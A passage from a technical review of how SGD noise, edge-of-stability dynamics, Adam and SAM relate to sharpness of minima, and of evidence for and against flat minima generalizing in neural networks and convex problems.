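### The limit of small learning rates

A few months later, Li and colleagues described the whole path, rather than a visit to one point, in the limit where η goes to zero. To separate the fast motion from the slow, they matched each parameter setting near the surface of perfect fits with the point on the surface that gradient descent with infinitely small steps would reach from there. Following the ordinary gradient doesn't change this endpoint, so any change in it must come from the noise.

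They proved that over about 1/η² steps, the endpoint follows a limiting process that depends on the loss and the noise covariance. For label noise, the randomness disappears in the limit, and the parameters move along the surface in the direction that lowers the sharpness fastest. The large-step correction in R also disappears, because it depends on η.

The theorem also covers Gaussian noise. In that case the parameters drift towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues, which is another measure of flatness. But they also move randomly along the surface, and this movement doesn't fade as η shrinks. The parameters therefore never settle, which is consistent with the failure of Gaussian noise in the sparse regression model.

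Li and colleagues applied the result to a version of that model that allows positive and negative coefficients of any size. This gave the improved bound mentioned earlier, on the order of κ ln d examples when κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero. No method can improve on this order, and the bound holds with a constant learning rate if the rate is small enough. Gradient descent in the kernel regime needs on the order of d examples. With n examples, its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero, so with 10,000 coefficients and 1,000 examples, it is at least 90% of that error.

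To obtain this bound, they had to prove that the parameters reach the global minimum of the regularizer, which Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper does not guarantee. Their proof relies on the special structure of the regression model and doesn't specify how small the learning rate has to be.

### The same drift without added noise

Lee later studied a similar effect in gradient descent without noise. Full-batch training of neural networks often increases the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian until it reaches 2/η, the limit of stability. The eigenvalue then stays near 2/η while the loss keeps falling unevenly, although classical theory predicts that the parameters will diverge. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02 reached the limit of 100 after about 2,200 steps and stayed there.

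Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained this with the same third-derivative term. Let x be the displacement in the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Their simplified equations are

x ← −(1 + ηy)x and y ← y + η(α − βx²/2),

where α is the rate at which ordinary training increases the eigenvalue, and β measures how steeply the eigenvalue varies with the parameters. Once y is positive, x flips sign at every step and grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the oscillation reduces the curvature faster than training increases it. Eventually y becomes negative, x shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

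The oscillation here comes from instability, whereas in the 2021 paper it comes from random labels. As a result, label noise keeps lowering R as long as there is a slope to follow, while self-stabilization only stops the largest eigenvalue from rising far above 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee showed that gradient descent approximately minimizes the loss subject to that cap. They assume that only one direction is unstable and take the earlier rise in curvature as given.

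The two-weight model shows a single burst of this kind. With η = 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4, so the point (2, ½), which has a sharpness of 4.25, is unstable. A tiny initial error grows and alternates in sign, and each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r², exactly as with label noise. Hofmann's formula predicts that the sharpness falls past the limit and settles at about 3.75. The burst then dies out with the sharpness still well above its minimum of 2.

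In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Jeremy Cohen, Damian, Lee and colleagues extended this approach to several unstable directions at once, and to RMSProp, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. A central flow is a differential equation for the training path with its oscillations averaged out. In their experiments on neural networks, central flows accurately predicted the long-run course of training. They derived the equations by informal reasoning and checked them numerically, but did not give a proof like that of the 2021 theorem. They considered only full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise.

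## When noise favours flat minima, and when flat minima generalize

At a perfect fit, label noise is weakest where the loss is flattest, so parameters that drift towards weaker noise also drift towards flatter minima. With other kinds of noise, parameters can drift towards weaker noise without moving towards flatter minima.

### Minibatch noise that never settles

With a small learning rate, the drift from label noise weights the curvature in every direction equally. Other noise makes the parameters oscillate more in some directions than in others, so the drift gives more weight to curvature in those directions, and this weighting can change as the parameters move.

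Damian and colleagues built an example in which this goes on forever. It has six parameters, x, y and z₁ to z₄, and 13 training examples, all with the label 0. The output on one example is x² + y² − 1, which keeps the point (x, y) on a circle of radius 1. Eight other examples form contradictory pairs, with outputs such as (1 − y)z₁ − 1 and (1 − y)z₁ + 1. The contradictions keep the minibatch noise from fading at the best compromise, z₁ = 0. The outputs on the last four examples, such as (1 − x)z₁, add curvature but no noise when z₁ to z₄ are zero.

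At (x, y) = (1, 0), the output (1 − x)z₁ is zero for every z₁, so that example does not restrain z₁, which oscillates more than z₂, z₃ or z₄. The curvature in the z₁ direction is proportional to (1 − x)² + 2(1 − y)², and the drift lowers it by increasing y. Once the point reaches (0, 1), z₄ oscillates most, which makes x decrease. On the other half of the circle, z₂ and then z₃ oscillate most and drive the motion. In simulations the point kept circling anticlockwise, though the paper does not prove that it must.

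By direct calculation, the sharpness is the same everywhere on the circle, so moving around it never makes the solution flatter. No fixed penalty could produce such a path, because a penalty that decreased all the way around would have to be lower at the end than at the start, yet these are the same point and so have the same penalty.

### Unequal noise across outputs

Label noise can favour sharp minima when a model has several outputs. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theorems about label noise covered only models with one output. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several layers of weights in turn, and let the amount of label noise differ between outputs. The noise could be drawn afresh at every step or consist of fixed errors that the model cannot fit.

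As a stand-in for SGD, they minimized a modified loss, which adds η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient to the training loss. When η is very small, this selects the global minimizers of the training loss with the weakest gradient noise. If every output has equal, independent label noise, these are also the flattest solutions. Otherwise, the modified loss gives more weight to the noisier outputs, whereas sharpness weights all outputs equally.

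In a small case, the model has two layers, two inputs and two outputs, and the correct outputs equal the inputs. The label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and σ on the second. The table, calculated from the model's equations, compares the flattest solution with the one the modified loss selects. Gradient noise here means the average squared length of a single example's gradient.

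| σ | Gradient noise, flattest | Gradient noise, selected | Sharpness, flattest | Sharpness, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 404 | 313 | 8 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 40,004 | 28,569 | 8 | 146 |

With σ = 10, the selected solution has 23% less gradient noise than the flattest one but is more than twice as sharp. Every hidden-layer signal adds noise to the second-layer weights of the noisy output. The selected solution therefore has a small first-layer weight, about 0.38, on the hidden signal for the quiet output, and a large second-layer weight, about 2.7, to compensate. This large weight makes the solution sharp but adds little noise, because the quiet output's errors are small.

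In general, the selected sharpness grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, so it has no upper limit as κ increases. It doesn't depend on where training starts, so a network that starts below the selected value becomes sharper during training and one that starts above it becomes flatter. A rise or fall in sharpness during a run is therefore weak evidence of which minima the algorithm tends to select.

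Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer, on regression and classification tasks. The networks reached sharper solutions as the label noise became more unequal. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to slow convergence. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, so noise was causing it. Their theory keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate, and they note that a very large learning rate might suppress the preference for sharp solutions.

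### Adam reduces a different sharpness

The kind of flatness that label noise favours also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the standard algorithm for training large language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient. Under label noise, SGD reduces the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries H_kk. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam instead reduces the sum of the square roots of these entries.

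The square root appears because Adam divides by the typical size of the label noise in parameter k, which is proportional to √H_kk. The drift therefore weights the slope of H_kk by 1/√H_kk, which gives twice the slope of √H_kk.

In the sparse regression model, this favours sparse solutions more strongly than the trace does. With 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, Adam's test loss dropped sharply at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the dataset grew. But in a matrix problem whose true solution had low rank, Adam ended with a higher trace and test error than SGD, so neither kind of flatness was better for both tasks. The proof assumes that Adam's running estimates change very slowly and that training uses no weight decay.

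### Label noise on CIFAR-10

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could improve an image classifier that fit its training data perfectly but generalized poorly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. They replaced BatchNorm with GroupNorm, which rescales each example's signals separately, so that the gradient for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

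One starting point came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. To make a worse one, they first trained the network to memorize random labels on ten partly blanked copies of every image, then trained it on the true labels. The resulting network classified the training images perfectly but reached only 48% on the test set. From each starting point, they ran SGD for 1,000 passes through the data, with batches of 256 images and a 20% chance of randomizing each label at every step. They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

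From the first starting point, training with label noise matched the accuracy of ordinary minibatch SGD from random weights. From the second, it came within 1 percentage point. Higher learning rates had a stronger effect, as the theorem predicts, and test accuracy rose as the estimated sharpness fell. The experiment shows that label noise can help a network recover from a bad starting point, but not that it improves on ordinary training.

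The CIFAR-10 experiment also can't show that flatness caused the improvement. The network's sharpness takes a lot of computation to measure, so Lee and coauthors estimated it from the average squared difference between the gradients with and without label noise. This quantity directly measures the noise. In the theory, it is proportional to the sharpness at a perfect fit, but a preference for weak noise would produce the same curves even if the true sharpness behaved differently. This matters because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while the theorem covers only two-class classification, and Xu and colleagues show that low noise and flatness don't always coincide when there are several outputs.

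### An informal generalization bound

Damian and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect flatter solutions to generalize. Their argument uses the all-layer margin, which Colin Wei and Ma proposed. For a correctly classified example, this margin is roughly the smallest combined disturbance to the network's layers that would change the prediction. Wei and Ma proved that the error on new data is small if the margins are large on the training data and the weights are not too big.

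If the output responds only weakly to changes in the weights, only a large disturbance will change the prediction. Ignoring smaller terms, 1/margin is at most about the length of the output's gradient divided by the output margin, which measures how clearly the network favours the correct class. At a perfect fit, the regularizer R limits the average squared length of that gradient, so lowering R tightens the bound on the error.

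The argument is informal because it drops the higher-order terms. The bound also contains the norms of the weights, which Damian and colleagues rely on weight decay to control. A tighter bound doesn't necessarily mean a lower error, since flattening the two-weight model doesn't change its predictions.

### Sharp networks that generalize

Laurent Dinh and colleagues made a similar point about deep networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but can make the minimum much sharper. Repeating this makes any network that generalizes well as sharp as desired. Low sharpness is therefore not necessary for good generalization, at least when sharpness is measured by the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

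Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues later compared many modern networks in *A modern look at the relationship between sharpness and generalization* (2023). According to *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023), Andriushchenko's group found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy, partly because some sharp models generalize well.

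Wen, Ma and colleagues showed that the flattest solutions do not always generalize, a question these results leave open.

### Flattest networks that memorize

Their main task is a version of XOR, the logical function that tests whether two inputs differ. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers with ReLU activations and train with squared error. Some have biases, adjustable constants added to the input of each hidden unit.

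If the network has no biases, the flattest solutions that fit the training data perfectly all generalize. Their average squared error on new inputs is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of training examples n is at least of order d log d. Learning the same task in the kernel regime takes on the order of d² examples.

When hidden units have biases, at least one of the flattest networks fails on every unseen input. This network gives each training example its own hidden unit. The inputs are corners of a d-dimensional cube, so a plane can separate any one corner from the others. With a bias, a unit's threshold can lie on such a plane, so the unit responds only to its own example. The network then labels every training input correctly and outputs 0 for all other inputs. Without a bias, a unit can't single out one example, because a unit that responds to one corner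 also responds to about half of the others.

The inequality that made (1, 1) the flattest point in the two-weight model also shows that the memorizing network is as flat as possible. Suppose one hidden unit responds to an example with strength z, and its outgoing weight is a. The squared length of the output's gradient is then a²‖x′‖² + z², where x′ is the input with an extra 1 for the bias. Since az must equal the label, ±1, the squared length is at least 2‖x′‖. The memorizing network reaches that minimum on every example. So does a network with four active units that computes the correct function everywhere, so the two are equally sharp and sharpness gives no reason to prefer either.

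To see which solutions training reaches, Wen and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. SAM is designed to lower the highest loss within a small distance r of the current parameters. In practice, it takes a step of length r up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. For the full training loss, the highest nearby loss at a perfect fit is about r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Earlier theory shows that with one example per batch and small steps, SAM favours a low Hessian trace, as label noise does. Wen and colleagues used this version, with 30-dimensional inputs and 100 training examples.

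| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified BatchNorm | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| With simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

LayerNorm rescales the hidden signals separately for each example. In the last row, a memorizing network and a correct one are again equally flat, but SAM reached a solution that generalized almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led it there, but the paper does not identify what.

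### Counterexamples in convex problems

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found similar failures in convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one. Gradient descent and SGD provably generalize well in the setting they study. The paper also uses a much stricter definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be zero everywhere within a fixed distance of the minimum.

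Their construction has slightly more than 2ⁿ weights for n training examples. Each example switches the penalty on each weight on or off at random, except for one weight whose penalty is always on. The chance that a given penalty is off in all n examples is 1/2ⁿ, so with 2ⁿ weights, the chance that at least one penalty never appears in the training data is about 63%. Making that weight large doesn't change the training loss but raises the loss on about half of all new examples. The solution is flat because the training data contain no information about that weight. In the same problem, a sharp minimum at the edge of the zero-loss region has no error on new data.

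In related constructions, an exact version of SAM converges to a flat minimum that generalizes poorly. The practical version can also generalize poorly, and in another construction it converges to a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. These are worst cases with carefully chosen losses and settings. With only 20 training examples, the first construction needs more than a million weights, and it also has flat minima that generalize well. The results rule out a general guarantee that flat minima generalize well, but they don't show how often flat minima generalize poorly in practice.

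### Sharpness in trained networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues used two measures of sharpness designed to stay the same when layers are rescaled. They trained several kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. For each of ten random seeds, all versions started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The regularized networks, even those trained with SAM, often reached sharper minima by these measures. They still generalized better, gave more reliable confidence estimates and were more robust to corrupted images.

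A smaller experiment suggests one reason. They trained a network to separate two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. It still classified all the test points correctly, but its sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp solution may reflect a task that needs a precise boundary. Random labels also produced sharp solutions, much sharper by one of the measures, so sharpness can accompany either memorization or a correct solution to such a task.

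The relationship also varied between training methods. Among networks without regularization, flatter solutions tended to have smaller gaps between training and test performance. Augmentation and weight decay change the training objective, so comparing networks with and without them does not directly test flat against sharp solutions to the same problem.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, came closer to such a test by varying the amount of data. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, then measured all the solutions on the loss from a small subset. To estimate the volume of the low-loss region around each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions until the loss exceeded 0.1. The networks trained on more data also fitted the small subset, but the low-loss regions around their solutions were much smaller. These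 solutions were sharper on that loss but generalized far better.

Networks that had also trained on wrongly labelled examples occupied small regions too, and they generalized badly. Fan and colleagues conclude that on a given dataset flat minima generalize better than most sharp ones, but the best solutions can be sharp and hard to find. They also found that when only the batch size varied, networks in larger regions tended to have higher test accuracy, much as Keskar and colleagues had reported. The link between flatness and generalization therefore depends on which solutions a study compares.

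### When flatness controls a useful norm

In several models, flatness improves generalization by limiting a norm that measures how complex the solution is. In the sparse regression model, this is the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. In the matrix problem where SGD beat Adam, Khashayar Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2023 that minimizing the trace of the Hessian is roughly equivalent to minimizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Minimizing the nuclear norm favours low-rank solutions, so flatness helps when the true matrix has low rank.

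The positive result for XOR works the same way. Wen and colleagues multiply the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight, and prove that the sum of these products is small in every flattest network without biases. The generalization bound follows from this.

With biases, low sharpness no longer limits that sum. In the memorizing network, the product for each unit is 1/ε, where ε sets how narrowly the unit responds to its own example. As ε shrinks, the product grows without limit, but the sharpness stays at its minimum because it depends only on the unit's outgoing weight and its response to the training inputs. In the experiments on networks with biases, gradient descent with weight decay, which limits the weights directly, reached a sharper solution than SAM but generalized much better.
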